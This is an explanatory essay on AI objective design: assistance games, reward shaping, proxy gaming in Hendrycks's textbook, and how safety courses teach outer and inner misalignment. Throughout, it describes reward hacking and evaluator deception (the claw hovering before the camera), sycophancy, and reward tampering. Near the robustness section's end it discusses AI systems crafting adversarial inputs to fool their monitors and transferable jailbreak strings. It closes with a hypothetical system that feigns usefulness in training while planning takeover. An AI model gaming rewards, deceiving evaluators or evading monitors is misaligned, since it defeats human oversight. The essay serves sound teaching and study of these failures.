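| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

She is indifferent between paperclips and the mixed choice when 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. She is indifferent between staples and the mixed choice when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446. She should therefore make one of each when θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554.

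If Robbie knows that she is playing this way, his response stays the same. When he sees one of each, he now infers that θ averages 0.5, so 50 of each is the best batch. When he sees two paperclips, he infers that θ is above 0.554 and averages about 0.78, so 90 paperclips are best. By the same reasoning, 90 staples are best when he sees two staples. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

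Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to Harriet, slightly more than the 1.00 she gets from one of each. But Robbie would then make 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and raises the total to 51. Harriet teaches and Robbie learns without being told to, because both are rewarded for the same outcome and Harriet's action affects what Robbie believes.

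The gain from teaching is small in this example. Without any information from Harriet, Robbie would make 50 of each, worth 50. If she acts as though he weren't there, the average total across all values of θ is 69, including 1.5 from her own work. Teaching raises it by only 25/92, to about 69.27. Even if Robbie knew θ exactly, the average would be about 69.28. Most of the benefit comes from Robbie watching her at all. The example shows that acting as an expert would is not always the best way to teach, but it gives little evidence of how much teaching matters.

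Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in simulation. A robot watched a demonstration on a grid, inferred which areas were valuable and then navigated by itself. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that only maximised reward. In one illustration, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited both valuable areas. But the demonstrator was an algorithm that knew how the robot would learn, so the experiment does not show whether real people would teach as well.

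An assistance game also depends on both players interpreting actions in the same way. The paperclip game has another equilibrium, in which Harriet makes the item she doesn't want and Robbie makes 90 of the other. If she strongly preferred staples and followed that convention while he followed the ordinary one, he would make 90 paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method for computing the best pair of strategies assumes that someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

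Later work has used larger games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking task in which the human sometimes does best by waiting, because picking up an ingredient might suggest the wrong recipe to the robot. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses deep reinforcement learning to train an assistant that helps a person build a structure in an environment based on Minecraft, though the assistant doesn't know the design in advance. This approach needs a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant's actions. If the model is poor, the assistant could misread its user, just as the robot in the paperclip game could misread a human who follows a different convention.

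### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, which chapter 22 covers, looks for the reward that observed behaviour maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds the behaviour that maximises it. Robbie used inverse reinforcement learning when he saw two staples and concluded that θ was below 0.5.

A robot should use the reward it infers to help the person, rather than simply copy it. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should want that person to have coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, "we don't want the robot to want coffee". They also object that standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as an expert whom the robot passively observes, which leaves out explaining, asking questions and practising under supervision.

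The inference also needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. Suppose Robbie thinks Harriet is equally likely to prefer paperclips or staples, and sees her make staples once. If he assumes she never errs, he becomes certain that she prefers staples. If she then makes paperclips twice, neither hypothesis can explain all three observations. If he assumes instead that she errs 10% of the time, his confidence that she prefers staples rises to 90% after the first observation and falls to 10% after the third. Allowing for mistakes lets him recover from a misleading observation, but only if his estimate of her error rate is reasonable.

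Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour can fit several rewards. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything Harriet does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a less trivial version. Suppose that Harriet either wants tea or is equally happy with tea and coffee, and that Robbie considers the two equally likely. If she wants tea she will make it for certain, and if she is indifferent she will make it half the time. When Robbie sees her make tea, his confidence that she wants it rises to

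1/(1 + ½) = 2/3.

Assuming that Harriet is more rational cannot raise this figure, because making tea is optimal under both hypotheses. Observing her on more mornings would help, unless exactly the same actions were optimal under both hypotheses, because Robbie would then have no way to tell the hypotheses apart. In that case, Harriet could teach him by doing something she would never do alone, as in the cooking task.

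### Reward shaping

Chapter 22 also covers reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to help a system learn faster. A robot that earns a reward only when it finishes a long task may take a long time to discover what works, so its designers might also reward progress along the way. The robot may then pursue these extra rewards and neglect the task.

The vacuum-cleaning agent from chapter 2 shows how this happens. It received one point per clean square at each of 1,000 steps, and earned 1,998 points by cleaning both squares immediately. If it can also dump dirt, and the designers add 2 points for each act of cleaning, the same behavior earns 2,002. But an agent that cleans both squares, then spends the rest of its time dumping dirt on one of them and cleaning it up, earns 2,499, with 1,499 points for clean squares and 1,000 for 500 acts of cleaning. The bonus has therefore made a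 good objective worse.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that designers can avoid this by deriving the extra rewards from a *potential function*, Φ, which gives a number to each state *s*. When the system moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the additional reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. The best policy then stays the same for any choice of Φ. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a long run that starts in state *s*₀:

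[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀). This depends only on where the system starts, so it changes every policy's score by the same amount. The cancellation requires either an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, or a task that ends in a state with zero potential. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that extra rewards without this form change the best policy in at least one environment.

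For the vacuum cleaner, let Φ be twice the number of clean squares and let γ be 1. Cleaning a square still earns 2 points, but dumping dirt on it now costs 2, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. Once the task ends and the potential returns to zero, the prompt cleaner's total is again 1,998 points and the other agent's is 1,499.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, whether or not the original reward was a good one. If a company rewards a tutoring program for test marks and drilling earns the most marks, shaping will help the program find the drilling strategy sooner. The guarantee covers only the best policy, so a system that is still learning may behave quite differently with and without the extra rewards.

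In inverse reinforcement learning, Robbie cannot tell from Harriet's optimal behaviour whether she has a given reward or its shaped version, because both lead to the same behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless, since the two rewards also lead to the same optimal behaviour in a new environment with the same discount factor. Other ambiguities are more serious, such as when Harriet takes the same road to work every day and may either like the view or just want the quickest route. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but if the road becomes slow, the best route for her depends on which is true.

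### Exercises

Students may have trouble finding practice on these topics in the book's online exercises. One copy of the collection, titled *Aritificial Intelligence* (sic), follows the chapter order of the third edition, which predates both games. A student who looks under chapter 18 there for exercises on assistance games will find a different topic.

A long-standing exercise on simple decisions, which Russell and Norvig adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is good preparation for the off-switch game. A buyer is considering a used car that costs $1,500 and is worth $2,000 in good condition. If it is in bad condition, it will need $700 of repairs. The buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the car is in good condition, and can pay $50 to have it tested. A good car passes the test with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.35.

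Buying a good car gains $500 and buying a bad one loses $200, so without the test the expected gain is

0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 200 = $290.

If the car passes the test, the probability that it is good rises to about 84%, and the buyer should buy it. If it fails, the probability falls to about 42%, but the buyer should still buy it because the expected gain is about $93. The test cannot change the decision, so it is worth nothing, and the buyer should not pay $50 for it. Robbie is in the same position when he is sure that Harriet will like the room.

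Exercises on ordinary games can also be adapted. In *Chapter 5*, a page of fourth-edition exercises on a course website, Russell and Norvig ask students to imagine an oracle that correctly predicts an opponent's move in any state, and then to redefine the game as a single-agent search problem. If Robbie had such an oracle for Harriet's answers, he could book only the rooms she would accept and earn the full 18 without asking her. Working through that version would show students that the off-switch result depends on Robbie being unable to predict her answers.

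## Proxy gaming in the Center for AI Safety's textbook

Russell and Norvig question whether machines should have fixed objectives. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, assumes that developers will have to train systems on imperfect objectives. He is more interested in how long such an objective keeps working when a system tries hard to maximise it. He covers this informally in the opening chapter, as one way people might lose control of an AI system, and at length in the chapter on the safety of single systems.

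### A broad and a narrow definition

Hendrycks defines a proxy as an approximate goal that is easier to measure than the *idealised goal*, which is the goal people care about, and that "seems likely to correlate" with it. In the earlier notation, the proxy is V and the idealised goal is roughly U. His examples of goals too hard to measure directly include justice and school quality. He is willing to ignore differences between the proxy and the idealised goal as long as both lead the system to the same decisions.

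The textbook defines *proxy gaming* in two ways. The broad definition covers any case in which a model optimises a proxy and the results are undesirable or harmful, judged by the idealised goal. A narrower definition, two pages later, requires the system to exploit errors in the proxy instead of pursuing the original goal.

His traffic example fits both. In a simulation, a system sets the speeds of cars on a motorway and of cars trying to join it. Its designers want to shorten the average commute, and they use the mean velocity of all the cars as a proxy. The system learns to keep the joining cars off the motorway so that the others never have to slow down.

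Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose that ten cars are on the motorway and two are waiting to join. If the two merge and everyone drives at 20 metres per second, the mean velocity is 20. If the two stand still while the other ten drive at 30, the mean is

(10 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 25.

A plan in which two drivers never get to work therefore scores better on the proxy. Average commute time would have ruled it out, because the time needed to cover a fixed distance grows without limit as speed approaches zero. A stationary car only adds a zero to an average of velocities, and faster cars can offset it.

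Readers who come from other courses will find some familiar terms missing. The book's index lists Goodhart's law but not outer alignment, misspecification, specification gaming or reward hacking, and the sections on proxies don't use those missing terms either. Hendrycks objects to the popular version of Goodhart's law because it suggests that a proxy is either reliable or useless. He prefers Goodhart's own wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure, and adds that some proxies withstand more pressure than others.

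### Optimisation pressure

Hendrycks calls the total effort put into optimising a proxy the *optimisation pressure*. It depends on the incentives, the optimiser's capability and how much time it has had. A diagram in the book shows a proxy drifting away from its target as the pressure increases. In Hendrycks's boat-racing example, points were a reasonable guide while the system was learning to steer, but stopped being one when it found a spot where it could collect them endlessly. The marks in the tutoring example followed the same pattern.

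The book gives no unit for optimisation pressure, which makes it hard to compare two systems. One simple way to make the idea concrete is to count the options that a system tries. Suppose that one option in a thousand is a loophole that scores higher than anything honest. A system that tries *n* options at random and keeps the one with the highest score will end up with a loophole with probability

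1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This probability is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. A developer who checked the proxy with a short search would probably find nothing wrong with it. The searcher in this example has no intelligence, so the concept shows that a long enough search can substitute for intelligence, which Russell and Norvig's warning about more intelligent machines does not cover. Like them, Hendrycks also expects intelligence to matter, partly because people will probably give more capable systems more power to act.

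### Why designers can't just choose a better proxy

Hendrycks argues that practical constraints often prevent people from replacing a bad proxy with a better one. He groups the causes into structural errors, limits to supervision and a lack of adaptivity.

Structural errors include leaving out things that people value. YouTube used watch time to find videos worth recommending, and some creators responded with misleading titles and increasingly extreme content. The company later added more metrics, but someone then has to decide how to weigh them. It is also unclear whose goal the proxy was supposed to represent, which matters because a metric could serve advertisers well but viewers badly. Hendrycks criticizes social media platforms in one chapter for giving people content they don't want, and criticizes YouTube in another for promoting videos its advertisers disliked.

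Delegation is another structural problem. A company that wants long-term profit might tell its sales department to raise quarterly sales. The department decides it needs more leads and measures its staff by the number of calls they make, so the staff make lots of short, useless calls. Even before anyone games the system, each step weakens the link to profit. If profit, sales, leads and calls each had a correlation of 0.9 with the next, and the errors were independent, calls would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with profit.

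Evaluators can supervise only as well as their view, time and judgment allow. In one experiment, people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated claw and chose the clip in which it seemed closer to grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only looked as if it had grasped the ball. A second camera would have shown that it hadn't. Evaluators can also be biased or rushed. A neural network trained to stand in for human judges may be too small, or have had too little training, to represent them well.

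A proxy that was adequate at the start can also fail because it stays the same while conditions change. Hendrycks compares this to a bank that improves its defences after a robbery, only for the robbers to change their methods. He recommends updating proxies, since a changing proxy is harder to game. In the tutoring example, a new style of exam each term might reduce the value of drilling from 5 marks an hour to 2, and the program would then do best by teaching. But updating has a drawback, which Hendrycks calls *proxy inflation*. If schools get better at teaching to the test, scores rise without any improvement in learning, and examiners have to keep raising the standard for the scores to remain meaningful.

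### The health-care algorithm

One of the book's examples is a commercial algorithm widely used by American health systems to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, based on signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted health-care costs instead of illness, and health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because of unequal access to care.

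Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 465 would go to Black patients instead of 177, so the algorithm was leaving out about 62% of the Black patients it should have chosen.

Hendrycks correctly writes in his first chapter that the algorithm recognised fewer than half as many Black patients as it should have. In the third chapter, he writes that it assigned them half as much care as equally sick patients. That is a different claim, because the estimate measures how many people were selected, not how much care each received.

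The evidence is also narrower than readers of the book might think. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues stated that their findings came from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre and might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, so a better proxy seems to have been available in this case.

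It is doubtful whether this was gaming. The case fits Hendrycks's broad definition, since optimising a poor proxy led to harm. But the algorithm did not find a loophole. If two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $6,000 because she has trouble getting appointments, an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier. Cost was also a poor guide to Black patients' needs from the beginning, rather than becoming one after it was used as a target. It would have been gaming if, say, hospitals had ordered unnecessary tests to push their patients' predicted costs above the threshold.

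Medical researchers have other names for the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* classifies it as *label bias*, the use of a biased stand-in for what a model should ideally predict. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes a misalignment between target and proxy, and adds that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is reliable and well measured. This is a practical reason to keep the case separate from the boat race, where anyone watching can see that something is wrong. The algorithm's mistake becomes visible only when someone compares its scores with a separate measure of illness, group by group.

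### The comparison with adversarial examples

The book's contents page lists proxy gaming under Robustness, alongside adversarial examples and Trojan attacks. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make a neural network go wrong. In a Trojan attack, someone plants hidden behaviour in a model that a particular input triggers. The Alignment section covers deception and power-seeking.

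Hendrycks groups them this way because he sees the same mechanism in both. A classifier's output stands in for the correct label, and an attacker searches for inputs where the two differ. For instance, an attacker can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people don't notice the change, but the classifier becomes 90% confident that it shows guacamole. A proxy likewise stands in for the idealised goal, and an optimiser that searches for high scores tends to find behaviour where the two differ.

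The book illustrates the attack with a classifier simple enough to solve by hand. An input has ten components, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, and the classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀.

The probability that the input belongs to class A is then 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). For the book's input *s* is −3, so the probability is about 5% and the classifier chooses class B. An attacker can raise or lower each component by 0.5. Every weight is either 1 or −1, so by choosing the right direction each time, the attacker adds 0.5 to *s* ten times over. This brings *s* to 2 and the probability to 88%. (The book's table contains a misprint. It gives the fifth altered value as 1.5, but the sum beneath it correctly uses 2.5. A student who works from the table will get *s* = 1 and a probability of 73%.)

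In general, if the attacker can change each component by at most ε, the largest possible change in *s* is

ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

The attacker's power therefore grows with both the number of components and the size of each change. In the book's one-component example, the same attack lowers the probability from 88% to 82%, and the decision stays the same.

Adversarial examples show why average accuracy is the wrong test of a proxy. A classifier can label almost every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on the ones an attacker picks. Similarly, scores on a fractions test might match teachers' judgements in every ordinary classroom, but the company would still know little about the lessons a program will find once it searches for high marks. To learn that, the company would have to search for bad lessons that score well.

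The calculation also complicates one of Hendrycks's recommendations. He writes that adding more information to a proxy generally makes gaming easy to prevent, although it may be too expensive. Suppose we add ten components to the classifier, each with a weight of 1 or −1 and each contributing −0.3 to *s*. All ten are evidence for the correct class, and together they lower the starting value of *s* from −3 to −6.

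| Information added | Highest *s* the attacker can reach | Probability of class A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 88% |
| Ten components that the attacker cannot change | −1 | 27% |
| Ten components that the attacker can change | 4 | 98% |

Extra information protects the classifier if the attacker cannot alter it, but otherwise may leave the classifier worse off than before. A second camera would help with the claw for the same reason, as long as the claw could not block both views at once.

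### What the comparison hides

Hendrycks acknowledges some differences between proxy gaming and attacks on classifiers. Someone who attacks a classifier usually wants it to be wrong, while the system playing the boat-racing game is optimising only for points and races badly as a side effect. Attackers have often used variants of gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers also use to train neural networks, whereas the optimiser in proxy gaming is usually a person or an AI agent. He thinks the two problems are becoming more alike.

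Proxy gaming also differs from fooling a classifier in which part of the system is attacked. Someone who fools a classifier is attacking the AI system, so its developers want to make that system more robust. In proxy gaming, the AI system being trained exploits the proxy, so the proxy needs to be robust. Making the AI system more capable could make the problem worse.

The comparison also depends on somebody knowing the right answer. Anyone can see that the altered photograph still shows a cat, so developers can add it to the training data with the correct label, a defence called *adversarial training*. Hendrycks considers this defence limited even for classifiers, because most versions assume unrealistically simple attacks and it often harms performance elsewhere. With an idealised goal, people may not agree on the correct label. Even a perfectly robust proxy can measure the wrong thing,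 and the health-care algorithm overlooked sick patients without anyone fooling it.

Finally, the book's coverage of objective misspecification is spread across several places. The claw example reappears in the section on Alignment, this time as *deceptive evaluation gaming*, in which a system gets a better evaluation by misleading its evaluators. Hendrycks defines deception as causing someone to believe something false, whether or not the system is aware of doing so, so the same movement of the claw counts as both proxy gaming and deception. Monitoring covers systems that develop goals different from their training objective, and the chapter on ethics discusses what the idealised goal should be. Hendrycks separates these topics because he uses the section on Alignment for the narrower problem of keeping AI systems under their operators' control. But a student who reads only that section will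 miss most of the book's material on objectives.

A participant in Hendrycks's earlier ML Safety Course ran into a similar difficulty. In an online review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the participant, an oil and gas engineer new to machine learning, found the line between robustness and alignment unclear. The reviewer asked why a model wouldn't be aligned if its goals carried over reliably from training to deployment, and suggested that the training goals might have been wrong to begin with. That problem is misspecification, which neither heading mentions. The course had put proxy gaming under Monitoring, so its placement has changed since then.

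The reviewer was also puzzled by the course's proposal to detect proxy gaming automatically by measuring how far a system's behaviour departs from that of a trusted system. The reviewer wondered whether, if the system is doing exactly what its designers told it to, such a detector would just measure how well they had specified the goal. Thomas Woodside, who helped to create the course, replied that designers often have both a good but expensive proxy, such as asking a large group of people, and a cheap one, such as a reward model. He said it would help a lot to know when the two were diverging without consulting the expensive one each time.

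Woodside's reply seems right. The tutoring company could use such a warning to decide when to send teachers to interview pupils. But the detector could reveal only departures from the expensive proxy, which might itself be flawed, and a system could fool the detector too.

### AI evaluator gaming

Hendrycks ends the section on robustness with this possibility, which he presents as a *tail risk*, an outcome that may be unlikely but would be extremely harmful. As AI systems do more, people may become too slow or unreliable to check their work and may leave this to other AI systems. Some of these evaluators would act as a system's proxy by scoring its behaviour during training. Others would screen the outputs of deployed systems or watch for signs of catastrophic misuse and systems escaping control.

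A system that games its training evaluator learns from an inaccurate representation of what people value, while one that can craft adversarial examples against its monitors makes them useless. Hendrycks thinks the second case could be worse than ordinary proxy gaming, because the system would be actively working against human values instead of damaging them by accident. He is especially worried about AI systems that help develop their successors, since a flaw in the evaluators could then let an unsafe successor pass.

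He admits that nobody knows whether evaluators or the systems they evaluate will have the advantage. His evidence that the systems may have it comes from research on adversarial examples, where attacking has historically been easier than defending. For example, researchers have automatically generated strings of characters that make chatbots comply with harmful requests, and the strings also worked on models that weren't used to develop them.

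Hendrycks also doubts that more evaluators would be enough to catch subtle attacks. If three evaluators each wrongly approve 10% of bad outputs and their mistakes are independent, all three approve only 0.1%. But if they have the same blind spot, as the attacks on chatbots suggest they might, all three still approve 10%. Even at 0.1%, a system that could try 1,000 bad outputs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past all three.

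That calculation depends on the system being able to keep trying, so the evidence from adversarial examples is stronger for some evaluators than for others. Training is close to a deliberate search for outputs that fool the evaluator, because the system produces enormous numbers of outputs and the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. A monitor on a deployed system is less vulnerable if it can shut the system down after the first suspicious output. The system could still succeed if it had already found an attack elsewhere, for instance by practising on a similar monitor.

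### Questions on the book's website

The website's page for the section, *Robustness*, has three review questions with model answers. They ask how inaccurate proxies can lead to harm, what example illustrates Goodhart's law, and why relying on AI systems to evaluate other AI systems could be risky. The page *Single Agent Safety* has two discussion questions for the whole chapter, neither of which mentions proxies. One asks students to summarise the safety challenges in a section of their choice, and the other asks what links they see between the challenges. Participants in the linked course also have a weekly two-hour group session with a facilitator, according to *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*.

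The model answer to the question about Goodhart's law is the story of Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government tried to reduce the number of rats by paying residents for rat tails. According to the model answer, people just cut off the tails, which increased the rat population over time. In the book, Hendrycks adds that residents also bred rats for their tails.

A full answer should show that tails were a good measure at first and that the bounty itself made them a bad one. The figures in this table are invented, on the assumption that every tail comes from a different rat. Figures for the rat population are relative to what it would have been without a bounty.

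| Stage | Rats killed | Rats clipped and released | Rats bred, clipped and released | Tails | Effect on population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents hunt rats | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Some start clipping | 60 | 80 | 0 | 140 | −60 |
| Some start breeding | 20 | 100 | 80 | 200 | +60 |

In the first row, each tail means one fewer rat. In the last row, the government pays for twice as many tails and has more rats than if it had done nothing. The table also shows a gap in the model answer. Clipping a rat's tail and releasing the rat leaves the population as it would have been without the bounty, so clipping can make the bounty useless, but the bounty becomes harmful only if residents breed rats.

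## Outer and inner misalignment in BlueDot and similar courses

Many introductory safety courses rely on the term outer misalignment, which Hendrycks's textbook does not use, and teach it paired with inner misalignment. Students on these courses have to decide whether the training objective was wrong or the system pursued something else, and even specialists disagree about how to tell.

### Ngo's curriculum and its exercise

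Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* (2022) introduces outer and inner misalignment in the second of its eight weeks. Ngo equates outer misalignment with reward misspecification, and inner misalignment with goal misgeneralisation. In the notation used earlier, U is the intended objective and V is the reward. If W is the goal the trained system pursues, outer misalignment is a gap between U and V, and inner misalignment is a gap between V and W.

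Ngo explains in a note how V and W can differ. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the system, but the system doesn't use the reward function while it plays a game or carries out a task. Its behavior comes from those past adjustments, which could have instilled any goal that correlated with high reward during training. Ngo compares this to human evolution, which left people caring about things that used to correlate with genetic fitness. He calls those things proxies for fitness, so "proxy" here refers to W, whereas in Hendrycks's book it refers to V.

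Participants choose one exercise a week. One option is to explain why it would be wrong to describe the agents in *Specification gaming* as displaying goal misgeneralisation, and then propose a toy experiment that could demonstrate it.

Those agents did what they were rewarded for. In one case, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the bottom face of the red block. The robot flipped the red block over instead. If each block is 3 cm tall, the red block's bottom face is 3 cm above the table whether the block is properly stacked or lying upside down on the table. V is the same in both cases but U is not, so the designers chose the wrong V. The robot also flipped the block during training and was rewarded for it, so the behaviour didn't come from a goal generalising to a new situation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification,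 in which the red block's top face must also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

This answer shows that the reward was wrong, but not what the robot's goal was. A robot that learned to flip blocks might keep flipping them in a new setting where flipping earns no reward. A single system can therefore have both outer and inner misalignment.

For the second part of the exercise, suppose the designers adopt the fuller specification and put a blue and a green block on the table. In every round of training, the blue block is on the left. The robot could learn to stack the red block on the blue one or on whichever block is on the left.

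| Learned goal | Blue always on the left | Blue always on the right | Blue on the right in 10% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack red on blue | 100% of rewards | 100% | 100% |
| Stack red on the left-hand block | 100% of rewards | 0% | 90% |

Training with the blue block on the left gives the algorithm no reason to prefer either goal. The test is to swap the blocks afterwards. If the robot neatly stacks red on green, it has misgeneralised its goal. If it just drops the block, it has not shown that it is pursuing any goal, because *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes competence in its definition. The remedy in the last column is to vary the training rounds, and the reward doesn't need to change.

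### Where courses put the topic

In early 2023, BlueDot gave similar amounts of time to outer and inner misalignment. In the notes *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, course participant Reynolds (2023) lists about 80 minutes of material for the week on reward misspecification and instrumental convergence, and about 95 minutes for the following week on goal misgeneralisation.

By March 2024, neither outer nor inner misalignment had its own session. BlueDot Impact taught the distinction in a session called "What is AI safety?" and returned to it in the next one, on learning from human feedback. It issued updated plans that June. In January 2026, its technical course covered the topic in the first unit, "The technical challenge with AI", which had an hour and 50 minutes of resources. No title in the unit included the terms inner misalignment or goal misgeneralisation. Participants may still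 have encountered inner misalignment in one of the core readings, Ajeya Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, which Ngo had recommended in 2022 for tying together that week's ideas.

BlueDot Impact's May 2026 outline keeps this first unit and follows it with "Training safer models", which includes 50 minutes on feeding AI good data and 70 minutes on teaching it right from wrong. A July list of courses still has no separate course on alignment. Over three years, misspecification has gone from a named unit to a couple of readings in an introduction. However, titles are weak evidence of what people discuss in the sessions.

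MAIA, the student group at MIT, has kept the older arrangement, with one week on outer alignment and one on inner alignment. *Week 3* introduces inner alignment as the question of whether a model's goals match its training objective "even when that objective is correct". But one of that week's core readings is Anthropic's research on models that learned to hack their rewards and then misbehaved more broadly, and those models did not have a correct objective. MAIA also recommends the paper on this research for the week on outer alignment. The two best-known papers on goal misgeneralisation, which fit the Week 3 definition much better, are only in the third tier of readings.

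The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook from the French centre CeSIA, has a chapter on specification. It begins with reinforcement learning and Goodhart's law, then covers reward misspecification, which the Atlas treats as another name for the outer alignment problem. The chapter also covers *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, for instance by altering a sensor or the stored reward value. MAIA's summer 2026 outline lists reward tampering under inner alignment.

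Suppose the tutoring program learns to change marks in the school's database. This could be classed as outer or inner misalignment, depending on how V is defined, and the program's behaviour doesn't settle which is right. If V is the mark in the database, the program has maximised V and the company chose a poor V, so the failure is outer. If V is the mark the pupil earned in the test, the program is pursuing something other than V, so the failure is inner.

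The Atlas also says that reward hacking does not always require misspecification, because a reward that captures the task perfectly can still have a buggy implementation. A student who has just learned that misspecification and outer misalignment are the same thing will not know how to classify such a bug.

### Explaining, labelling and patching

In the case-study exercise from BlueDot's 2024 plans, participants work in pairs and take turns explaining a case to each other for seven minutes. Two to four participants then retell the case they heard to the group, over about 21 minutes.

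The health-care algorithm from the previous section would make a good case. It was supposed to find the patients who most needed extra help, but it found the patients who would cost the most. This is outer misalignment, because the developers trained it to predict costs and it did so. A partner who can recall the intended goal, the actual result and the type of misalignment, and explain why it is that type, has understood the case.

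The weak point is the final check, in which the person who first explained the case confirms whether each retelling is accurate. If that person mistakenly thought the algorithm had learned the wrong goal from a correct objective, the partner will repeat the error and be told it is right. An alert facilitator could catch this, but the BlueDot Impact plan includes no answers to check against.

The following session has a table of ten problems with chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns to give answers that people rate highly. The problems include inventing facts, giving in to users who try to get around the rules, and refusing to say where to buy coke because the chatbot has confused cola with cocaine. Each participant picks a problem, guesses its cause and labels the problem outer misalignment, inner misalignment or neither. The "neither"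 option improves on the earlier exercise. It suits the problem of safeguards that someone can remove by retraining the model, since the original training may have worked as intended.

The first row concerns chatbots that repeat the user's opinions. The people rating answers may have preferred to hear their own views, in which case the feedback rewarded agreement and the problem is outer misalignment. Or the raters may have marked down flattery whenever they saw it, but seen it only in conversations about facts. If the chatbot then learned to correct factual mistakes but please people about everything else, the problem looks more like inner misalignment.

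To choose between these explanations, a participant would need the training records. Suppose the records contained 200 comparisons between an answer that agreed with a mistaken user and one that corrected the mistake. If the raters chose the agreeable answer 130 times, the feedback was bad. If they chose the correction 195 times, the feedback was mostly good, and the chatbot probably generalised badly from it. Participants have seven minutes and no records, so they can at best give a conditional answer.

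Later in the session, students try to make a real chatbot show the problem. BlueDot's staff could reproduce eight of the ten problems with ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2024. The exercise is a good way to convince people that the problems are real, but it does not help them label a problem as outer or inner misalignment, because flattery, for example, looks the same whatever caused it.

*Week 6*, a discussion plan for groups reading an alignment textbook, has participants write down a goal, a way of measuring it and the problem that results. For machine learning examples, they also propose an "improvement on the margin" and look for new problems it might cause. In the plan's school example, the goal is long-term learning and the measure is a single two-hour exam. The problem is that students study just before the exam and soon forget most of the material.

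The same steps can take that example further. One improvement would be to repeat the exam six months later and use the average mark. The marks below are invented.

| Way of studying | First exam | Second exam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Cramming once | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Cramming before both exams | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When only the first exam counts, students who cram do best. Adding the second exam makes steady work better than cramming once, but cramming twice is better still. The school could hold the second exam without notice, which would bring the crammers' average back down to 55. Teachers might respond by revising the examined topics all year and dropping everything else, which would be the next problem to write down.

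A few rounds of this exercise teach students to test a fix before trusting it. Jones also found that BlueDot's discussions went better when participants had to improve a proposal than when they only had to criticise it. But the worksheet covers only outer misalignment. Every row starts with a faulty measure and ends with a better one, which doesn't fit the robot that stacked red on green, because it already had a good measure and needed more varied training.

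A later activity in the same plan gives participants a chance to consider inner misalignment. They vote on the statement that the alignment problem is solved once a reward function perfectly matches an individual's values. Anyone who understands inner misalignment should disagree.

### A quiz for researchers

Rohin Shah, first author on *Goal Misgeneralization*, tried a similar labelling exercise on specialists. He asked them to imagine an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Human programmers check each request, and the system earns a reward if they merge it. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. Once deployed, the system builds farms where it forces people to merge useless changes all day.

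In a second version of the story, the system had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful code to make people trust it, and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

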